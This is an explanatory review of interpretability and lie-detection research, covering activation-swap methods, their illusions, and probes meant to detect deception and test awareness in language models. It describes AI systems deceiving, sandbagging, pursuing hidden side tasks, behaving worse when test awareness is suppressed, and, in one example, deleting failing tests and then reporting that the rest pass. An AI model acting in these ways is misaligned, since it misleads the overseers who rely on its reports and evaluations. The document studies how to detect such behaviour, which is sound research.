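- Recipient: "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to"

The right continuation is "Mary" for both inputs, and only the order of the names differs. Earlier work by Wang and others suggested that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers then avoid that position and copy the other name. In the donor, the repeated name came second. If this signal reaches the recipient, the later heads should avoid the recipient's second name, "Mary", and copy "John".

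To test this, the researchers run the recipient and record the margin $m$, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". They run the donor and save one activation. Then they run the recipient again with the saved activation in place of its own, and record the new margin $m'$. The effect of the swap is

$$1 - \frac{m'}{m}.$$

An effect of 0% means the swap didn't change the margin, and an effect above 100% means the model now prefers "John". The average margin before any swap was about 3.5, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John".

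Swapping the whole residual stream at the last token after layer 8 had an average effect of 123.6%. Swapping all the MLP neurons in layer 8 had an effect of −8%, making the model slightly more confident in "Mary". The residual stream therefore carries the signal about name order at this point, and that layer's MLP block contributes little to it.

Since "Mary" is correct in both prompts, a swap that merely carried over the donor's answer could not produce "John". The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" have different answers, so a swap between them could change the output just by carrying over the donor's answer. Near the end of the model, such a swap would show only that an activation containing the word "Paris" makes the model write "Paris".

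### Testing an algorithm

A swap can also test a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it first computes $x + y$, stores the sum at some location, and then adds $z$. Give it the recipient $(1, 2, 3)$, for which the output is 6, and replace the activation at that location with the one from the donor $(4, 5, 6)$. The hypothesis predicts

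$$(4 + 5) + 3 = 12.$$

If the location held only $x$, the output would be $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$. If no later part of the network read the location, the output would stay at 6, although a probe there might still predict $x + y$ perfectly.

Geiger and colleagues call such a swap an *interchange intervention*. If the network's output matches the algorithm's for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning a simpler description that behaves the same way under corresponding interventions. The match is rarely perfect, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

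The adder also shows how swaps and probes can support different conclusions about the same location. A probe might decode $z$ from a location because the activation there correlates with $z$. But if swapping that activation always changes the output as a change in $x + y$ would, the network does not use that location to carry $z$.

The team applied the method to two models that judge the logical relation between sentences with many words like "every" and "no". An algorithm generates the labels by working out the relation between matching phrases and combining the results. A BERT model reached 88% accuracy on a hard test of generalisation, and swapping its activations showed that it partly followed the algorithm's causal structure. A simpler recurrent network reached 46%, and swaps found no such structure in it.

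### Learning what to swap

A property may occupy one direction of an activation that also carries much else. Researchers can swap just that part. With a vector $v$ of length 1, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the donor's and recipient's activations, the new activation is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

This replaces the recipient's component along $v$ with the donor's and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns $v$, or a subspace of several dimensions, by keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting $v$ so that the model's output after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. Unlike a probe, which is trained to predict a label, DAS is trained to find a direction that changes the output correctly when swapped.

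Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the name-order signal in two places, then tested the resulting directions on sentences with new names, objects and wording.

| What the researchers swapped | Average effect | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
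| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the residual stream passes several checks. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive (about 0.03 would be typical by chance). The second row of the table is puzzling because swapping one direction among the MLP neurons removes almost half the margin, but swapping all of the neurons, which includes that direction, has no similar effect.

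### A route the model never uses

Two coordinates are enough to explain the puzzle. Let $a$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the concept, and suppose nothing later reads it. Let $b$ drive the output but be 0 on every ordinary input. The donor's activation is $(1, 0)$ and the recipient's is $(-1, 0)$. Swapping $a$ alone changes nothing, because the model ignores $a$. Swapping $b$ alone changes nothing, because both values are 0. Now swap along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The donor's amount of $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the recipient's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$:

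$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The value of $b$ is now 1, and the output changes. The swap has taken the difference in $a$ and written it into $b$, which the model never does on ordinary inputs. The result makes it look as if the model stores the concept along $v$ and uses it, which Makelov and colleagues call an *interpretability illusion*.

Swapping both coordinates together exposes the problem, because it gives $(1, 0)$, which leaves the output unchanged, just as swapping all the MLP neurons failed to produce "John". Removing $v$ would not expose it, because that also changes $b$, turning $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, -0.5)$.

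This can easily happen in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on what it writes. Almost any feature of the text will correlate with some of these dimensions, which can then serve as $a$. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one.

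### Is it an illusion?

DAS's developers object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that a faithful representation may well overlap with dimensions that later computation ignores, because the inputs determine how activations vary and this variation need not avoid those dimensions. They therefore consider a direction like the one in the MLP block a discovery about the network's geometry.

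Wu and colleagues support this with a toy network from the original paper. It copies its input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The third coordinate plainly carries the signal, so swapping it should count as faithful. But when they remove the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, only 20% of the effect remains. With $x = 1$ in the recipient and $x = 5$ in the donor, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. So the test seems to reject a good direction.

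This calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than the length of 1 that the swap formula requires. Rescaling it restores the full effect, and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues are still right that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, but for a different reason. The output depends on only one direction of the hidden activation, so every candidate, including the illusory $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, leaves the same vector after rescaling and passes.

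Some of their criticisms of the experiments are stronger than others. They regard 4.2% changed answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that an effect of 50% could mean a trivial shift in probability, from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is possible, but GPT-2's typical margin was large, at 3.5, and cutting it by 46.7% lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. They have a stronger case against a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the donor's answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

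The two teams agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too found an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. The teams disagree about what it means when swapping a single direction changes the model's answer but swapping the whole component that contains it does nothing. Such a direction does show what the network could be made to compute, but the full swap and the random-weight control are strong evidence that it doesn't produce the model's ordinary answers. This evidence falls short of proof because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, a component could in principle hold two signals that normally cancel.

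The reply also shows that the two most important heads in a layer can carry too little of the signal to control the answer. In layer 8, leaving out heads 6 and 10 reduced interchange accuracy most, which agrees with Wang's earlier analysis. But a direction trained on head 6 alone scored 0%, and one trained on both heads scored less than 20%.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

The same geometry may explain a puzzling result in model editing. Meng and others used a form of patching to find MLP layers that seemed to store facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and then changed such a fact by editing the weights of one layer. In 2023, Hase and others found that these edits also worked in layers where, according to the patching results, the fact was not stored, so those results were a poor guide to where an edit would succeed.

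Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism. The edit replaces the block's output weights $W$ with $W + p\,q^\top$, so for neuron activity $x$ the block now writes an extra

$$(q \cdot x)\,p.$$

The vector $q$ only has to respond to the subject, here the Eiffel Tower, and $p$ only has to push the model towards the new answer. Neither requires the layer to have stored the old answer. In GPT-2 XL, the team found that changing the activations along one direction could often closely imitate such an edit. When they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output of $W$, the new answer gained less than a thousandth of the probability it could have gained.

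An edit that makes a model refuse, or stop lying, could likewise succeed in a layer that played no part in the original behaviour. Makelov and colleagues also cite work showing that editing one fact often fails to change other facts that follow from it, as we would expect if the edit adds a new response without changing what the model already stores.

### Maps that can fit anything

DAS assumes that the variables lie along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that assumption. The researcher now applies an arbitrary reversible map to the activation, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and maps back. They proved that under five assumptions any algorithm is then a causal abstraction of any network:

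- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Intuitively, a flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. No two inputs share an activation, so each activation identifies its input. The map can then send each swapped combination to an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts, because every output has an activation that produces it. The network does little more than convert that activation into an output.

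The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on the name task, using an algorithm with one variable for name order. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely.

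One way to make the claim meaningful again is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that carries a causal variable in non-linear form. This gives the restriction some support, but only weak support if most searches used linear methods. Another way is to require that the maps generalise. The non-linear maps did well on new sentences built from familiar names but poorly on sentences with names absent from the training set, so a researcher would have caught the problem by holding out whole names, but not by holding out sentences alone. As a further check, researchers can run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, as they do with probes.

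Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allowed a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. In Pythia-1B, this was enough to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, as if English required "the man is" but "the woman are", although the model had learned no such rule. The map joined a direction that separates men from women to another that controls verb number. Unlike $a$ and $b$ in the earlier example, both directions can be in ordinary use, for different purposes.

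A second case is more plausible than that one, which was built to be absurd. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a researcher might expect it to keep a variable for carrying the one. The slightly more flexible map found a plane that seemed to hold this variable, and swapping activations in that plane changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. But removing the whole plane lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after removing random planes. The model may have compensated for the loss, but this is good evidence that it doesn't need the plane for addition.

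### What the benchmark measures

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter for a task. The best were attribution methods, which estimate the effects of many swaps at once, and methods that learn which parts of the model to keep. The other part tests how well methods find a causal variable inside an activation. DAS did best there, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons.

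DAS has an advantage over sparse autoencoders in the second part, because its training optimises nearly the same thing that the score measures, which is whether swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the benchmark, reports that methods with non-linear components substantially improved results on finding variables. Some of these gains may come from better maps of the model, and others from maps that are better at producing the required output. The carrying variable in *Parasite Features* comes from this benchmark, where purely rotational maps had failed to find it, so a method could score higher on that task by using a variable that the model doesn't use.

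### A decodable answer the model does not give

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, May 2026) uses both probes and swaps to study questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense. One prompt, for example, describes a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models with up to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right on 35% to 52.5% of the same 80 questions. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right causal direction but fail to express it.

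The researchers concede that the probe's labels were partly confounded with the format of the question. One prompt in each pair asks whether the first thing causes the second, and the other asks the reverse, so the probe may partly detect word order. When they trained probes on one of five wordings and tested them on the other four, accuracy averaged 67%.

To test whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the information, the researchers computed the main direction along which the paired prompts' activations differ at layer 27, and removed it. This reduced the difference between the model's next-token predictions for the two prompts by 96.3%, while removing a random direction barely changed it. But layer 27 is the model's last, and the direction is by definition the largest difference between the prompts there, so removing it would make the predictions more alike whether that difference concerned causes or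 word order. Erasing only the linearly readable label, with LEACE, reduced the difference in predictions by 21.6%, so much of the 96.3% reduction may have little to do with the label.

Changing the activations along this direction had no detectable effect on the answers. Accuracy was 50.0% before the change and between 48.7% and 51.2% after it. The researchers set the same value for every question, so a general shift towards "yes" could have corrected some answers and made as many others wrong. But the share of "yes" answers also changed little, from 67.5% to at most 71.3%. Ding and Zhang rightly call this inconclusive, since with 80 questions they could have missed a change of several percentage points.

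Finally, the researchers took the 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole activation at layer 27 with one from a similar question that it had answered correctly (the donor). The model then answered 57.1% of them correctly, compared with 31.0% for random donors. The researchers take this as evidence that the donor's activation is sufficient to correct the answer. But layer 27 is the last layer, so the activation at the last token fully determines the next word, and the model gives the donor's answer. The 57.1% is therefore the share of donors whose answer happened to be the one required. Repeating the swap at a middle layer, with donors whose answer is wrong for the recipient, would test whether the model can use the causal information.

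Changing the question gave better evidence that the model has this information. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time when asked whether one thing caused the other, but 98.8% of the time when choosing between two arrows labelled A and B. The correct arrow appears always to have been option A, so a preference for the first option could have inflated the score. That preference is unlikely to explain the whole score, because the model was right only 37.5% of the time when the researchers rewrote the yes-or-no question as options A and B, again with the correct one first.

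## Testing honesty probes on new kinds of data

Ding and Zhang ran a small transfer test by trying their probes on question wordings absent from the training data. In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one dataset and score it on another that keeps the property of interest but changes the features that accompanied it. If the probe fails, it was probably relying on one of those features.

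The most informative version reverses a confound. Let $y$ be $+1$ for an honest answer and $-1$ for a lie, let $c$ be a confound such as following instructions, and suppose the probe's score is

$$s = a\,y + b\,c,$$

with $a$ and $b$ both positive. If $c = y$ throughout the training data, the score is $(a+b)\,y$, and the probe looks perfect whatever the two weights are. On test data with $c = -y$, the score is $(a-b)\,y$. The AUROC is then 1 if $a$ is larger and 0 if $b$ is larger. An AUROC near 0 is therefore strong evidence that the probe reads the confound, while 0.5 shows only that it has lost the signal. A perfect score on the reversed data is weaker evidence than it seems, because $b$ could still be 90% of $a$.

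A transfer test can show which property a probe detects, at least among the properties that the new data distinguish. Like any probe score, it can't show whether the model uses that property. In Ghosh's persona experiment, the truth probes followed the persona's beliefs, but removing the probes' directions barely weakened the persona's effect on the answers.

### Negated sentences

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained early truth probes, classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. According to Bajwa and Poesio, Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes fail simple transfer tests, including on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that the probes may have found features that merely correlate with truth in the training data.

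In 2024, Bürger and others answered with an account that needs two directions. Along the first, true sentences lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain "not". Along the second, the sides swap when the sentence is negated. The numbers in this example are made up, but the geometry is theirs:

| Sentence | True? | First direction | Second direction | Score of a probe trained on the first two sentences |
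|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain | no | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in France | no | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | 1 | −2 | −3 |

The second direction represents whether the sentence would be true with "not" deleted. For affirmative sentences, this is the same as whether the sentence is true, so affirmative data alone can't distinguish the two directions. The mean difference between the first two sentences points along $(1, 2)$, and a probe using this difference scores the false negation higher than the true one.

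Training on all four sentences fixes this. The true ones average $(1, 0)$ and the false ones $(-1, 0)$, so the mean difference lies entirely along the first direction. This account also explains why some probes get worse on negations without failing completely. If the second direction had values of ±0.5 instead of ±2, the probe trained on affirmative sentences would still rank the negations correctly, but with a smaller gap between true and false.

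*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a two-dimensional truth probe to test whether a detector has learned to detect deception or a pattern of phrasing. Sentence polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated) is one confound, but probes trained on both polarities have others.

### Reversing other confounds

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on answers from models playing 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each character got about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it agreed with the character's beliefs.

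In the simplest test, every true answer follows the ordinary system prompt and every false answer follows a character's prompt. A probe can succeed here just by detecting the prompt, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same character's prompt. Three further tests each reverse one confound:

- *Likelihood*: worked examples and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers make the false answer the more likely one.
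- *Persona belief*: the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- *Compliance*: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the false answer obeys. For 7 + 6, the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

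| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, affirmative and negated | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
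| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements in chat format, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two rows show an effect of format. Both probes were trained on the same statements, including negated ones, but the second used statements formatted as chat replies and was applied to the token that ends each reply. These changes raised the AUROC on the characters' answers from 0.628 to 0.899.

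Compliance was the most common confound. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the compliance test, and the exception scored below 0.5 on two other tests. Two of the probes in the table had perfect scores on the likelihood test but still usually ranked the obedient false answer higher, so likelihood alone doesn't explain the failures. A plausible explanation is that chat models learn to treat honesty as one of their instructions, so a lie in ordinary data also violates an instruction.

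The last row shows the researchers' own probe. They added training questions where the system prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly, and labelled each answer by whether it was correct. In these examples, the true answer is both unlikely and contrary to the instructions. The perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data around those confounds. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 when both answers are given under the same character's prompt is better evidence, although the new probe was also trained on an additional topic.

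The "Did you lie?" probe's score of 0.328 is harder to interpret. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is round *is* lying, so a probe that follows the character's beliefs should score below 0.5 here. But the same probe scored 0.993 on the persona-belief test, where its output matched the truth rather than the character's stated belief. On another model, Gemma 4, it was nearly perfect on all three reversed confounds but scored only 0.171 when both answers were under the same character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounds to find.

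Probes also transfer poorly in smaller models. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* trained probes on one of three deception datasets and tested them on the other two, in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset and 0.468 across the 30 transfer tests. The transfer mean could reflect near-chance performance in every test, or a mix of tests where the probes worked and tests where they ranked honest examples as more deceptive.

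### Models that believe the opposite of what they say

A lie has to contradict what the speaker believes. If a probe finds no lie in a model trained to claim that the sky is green, the probe may therefore be right. The model may now believe the claim, or it may have learned to produce the sentence without treating it as true or false. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. This makes earlier results on such models, good or bad, hard to interpret.

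When a prompt pressures a model to lie, researchers can check what the model believes by removing the pressure. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, uses data that count a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. Models trained to lie have no neutral state to return to, so Cooney and colleagues trained models that reason in writing before they answer, and looked for the hidden belief in the reasoning.

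They made 13 of these model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One organism invents citations on AI safety, another deliberately underperforms on maths questions in English, and others assume the user is a woman, or a man, and deny it when asked. To make one, they wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected the model's responses under it, had another model edit them lightly, and trained the original model to give these responses without the prompt.

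Since the training data included written reasoning, a model might have learned to recite the belief without holding it, so the researchers tested whether the belief affected tasks that never mention it. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use *allée*, not *allé*, when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. On such tasks, the gender organisms acted on the intended belief 60% of the time for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. This is good evidence of belief, but only for lies that some method can already detect. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection.

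They compared four detectors:

- A language-model judge reads the reasoning and the answer.
- A classifier uses the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions, asked after the possible lie.
- A probe follows Goldowsky-Dill's design, with training data that contrast honest and deceptive instructions.
- The "Did you lie?" probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to that question.

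On prompted lies, all four did better on more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, their accuracy had rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 with a general capability index. The results on trained liars were much worse. Each cell gives the median balanced accuracy for prompted lies in the same base models, then for the trained liars. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

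| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill's design | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The judge's balanced accuracy on the trained liars was 0.82. It had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected lies whose motive was visible in the written reasoning that the judge reads. The judge could miss lies whose motive doesn't appear in that reasoning.

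The two probes differ in balanced accuracy but have the same AUROC, which suggests that the threshold caused much of the first probe's collapse. The researchers set thresholds so that each probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. A probe that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well it ranks lies above honest answers. An AUROC of 0.75 is still a large drop, but it is better than chance. A threshold had also affected an earlier result. When Cooney and colleagues repeated Goldowsky-Dill's experiment, they found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of deceptive responses caught from at least 96% to 73.2%.

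Moving from prompted trivia lies to trained liars changes both the kind of lie and how the model came to tell it. To separate these, the researchers gave untrained models the system prompts they had used to make the gender organisms. Goldowsky-Dill's probe was near chance even without the training, so this kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The "Did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its drop on the trained models seems to come from the training.

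### Better results with broader data

Four months later, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reported much better results on some of the same models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, usually a *contextual* one, in which the reply contradicts something earlier in the transcript. The label therefore doesn't depend on which model is being tested.

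About three quarters of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true after an accurate answer and false after an inaccurate one, and "No" is the reverse. If the four combinations are equally common, neither the reply nor the accuracy of the first answer predicts the label on its own, so the probe has to use both. The researchers also controlled for length and number of messages.

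In one set of tests, some AI agents carrying out computer tasks were also told to pursue a hidden second task, and probes had to flag the steps that served it. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read only the agents' actions. The gap was larger at a strict threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, where one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen agent's harmful steps than the strongest open-weight monitor did.

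The comparison favours the probes in one respect. The monitors did not see the system prompt, while the probes read activations from an agent that had processed its instruction to pursue the hidden task. A probe could score better just by detecting that instruction. But this wouldn't be enough to classify every example correctly, because the harmless examples included earlier steps by the same agents.

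Text monitors can also be good at detecting lies like these. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection competition, reports that a small trusted judge caught most forms of deception by much larger models, partly by using its own knowledge as a proxy for theirs. When a lie can be detected from the text alone, a probe's success is weak evidence that it detects what the model believes.

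The harder test is an *introspective* falsehood, which a reader can't recognise without knowing what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of Cooney's organisms, all based on Qwen 3.6, and made an eighth, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider. They asked each organism about hidden goals it had and ones it didn't, and compared the false denials with the true ones. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms, and 0.63 for the maths organism.

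In these comparisons, the true and false denials come from the same model but concern different goals, and training had made one goal much more familiar than the others. The researchers also asked two model organisms the same question, where only one had the goal it asked about, and the AUROC was 0.995. These two models differ, so a side effect of training could contribute to that result. Neither design excludes every confound, but a single confound would have to explain both results.

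### Why the two studies differ

The disagreement is smaller than the headline results suggest, because the agents with hidden tasks were following instructions, and Cooney and colleagues also found that probes detect instructed lies well. Only the results on model organisms are directly comparable, and there the median AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

The larger training set can't be the whole explanation. Cooney's "Did you lie?" probe learned only from lies about which country a city is in, while the FIBS data range from games to misreported tool results. On the agent tasks, more data kept improving the probes up to the full set. For the organisms, however, a method with no training data did about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. This self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913,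 against 0.908 for the probe. Something about the test itself must therefore have made these lies easier to detect.

The choice of examples is probably one factor. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that the monitor had not flagged, which removed unclear cases from both groups. Cooney's data probably contained more unclear cases, since a judge that could read the reasoning scored only 0.82.

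The scoring method may also help. The newer probes score the transcript once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No", then take the difference, which cancels anything that raises or lowers both scores. On the agent tasks, rewording the question changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by no more than 0.06 in Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more.

The self-report result also gives evidence about causes. If the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" depend on whether the model has just lied, then some information about the lie affects the output. A probe alone can't show this, but the self-report result doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction to carry that information.

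The remaining difference concerns whether the model believes that it underperforms. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe did not fail on the maths organism, because the model may not believe this when it is asked. When they put an example of the behaviour in the context, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This is compatible with Cooney's check, which tested the model while it was doing maths. The cloud-provider organism gave a similar result. The probe flagged only 2% of its denials when the system prompt said that the customer was on the free plan, for which training had kept the model's behaviour close to normal.

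These explanations are plausible, but if researchers can attribute any missed lie to a missing belief, no result on a trained liar will count against the probe. Including the example in the context is a good test because it gives a prediction of when detection should return, but it also changes the task, since the transcript then contains evidence of the behaviour.

Both explanations of a missed lie are a problem for auditors. A model could have a harmful goal in one context and honestly deny it in another. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that it does not believe it has a certain goal. The FIBS results improve the case for the weak hope, but an AUROC of 0.81 on a lie whose content the auditors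 already know is far too low to support the strong one.

The FIBS data are also mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning. FAR.AI's *SynthDeception* (2026) adds more realistic agent scenarios from several domains to train new probes and test the FIBS ones. These scenarios are still synthetic, so they don't cover deception that arises on its own in real use.

All of these tests measure whether a probe detects false statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) questions an assumption behind using truth probes to detect deception. Anthropic points out that a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false, and Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly leave out misleading but true statements. Suppose an agent deletes the tests that its code fails and then reports, "All remaining tests pass." Even a probe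 that detects falsehoods perfectly would not flag this report, because it is true.

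## Probes in released models

A model's awareness that it is being tested can undermine a safety test. Developers therefore try to detect this awareness in the model's activations. They also try to suppress it and check whether the model then behaves worse.

### Reading test awareness in an open model

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports both probing and steering experiments on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its main probe was built from pairs of texts in which the model is asked whether it knows it is being evaluated. The texts in each pair differ only in the answer, yes or no. On a separate set of test and deployment prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

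The researchers conclude that the probe detects meaningful features rather than spurious correlations, but these baselines rule out only two confounds. Their own inspection suggests that format is a third. Prompts that the probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and it misclassified real users' requests that resembled benchmark maths questions. The probe also classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four deception tests as tests. The researchers take this as a sign that the model represents such tests as artificial, but the prompts may simply share a format with benchmarks.

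The steering experiment used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Llama answered 58.6% correctly when asked to do its best and 15.6% when told to underperform, or "sandbag". The researchers measured how much of this 43-point gap each intervention recovered. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5%, and steering with SAE features recovered at most 25%. Adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

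The partial success of the SAE features may be an artefact. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy, and a push that only made the model guess would recover

$$\frac{25 - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6} \approx 22\%$$

of the gap. A feature for Japanese emoticons, which has nothing to do with tests, recovered 21.8%. Even the best feature raised accuracy only to about 26%. The researchers themselves suspect that the features may have added noise without changing what the model took the situation to be.

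The paper suggests that the probes failed because Llama doesn't use this representation when it underperforms. That is plausible, since the model was following an instruction and didn't need to detect a test. The added sentence shows that text about deployment can change the behaviour, although it may have worked by overriding the instruction.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude models

Anthropic runs similar experiments on its own models and publishes the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers suppressing these representations in honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) and in longer conversations with an automated auditor. The suppression increased misaligned behaviour in Sonnet 4.5.

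Anthropic computed three vectors from matched prompts for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The first contrasts agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, and the second contrasts monitored with unmonitored outputs. The third represents behaving differently when observed. The researchers subtracted one vector at a time at all layers, at a strength of a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer. Higher strengths began to produce odd outputs. Their control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

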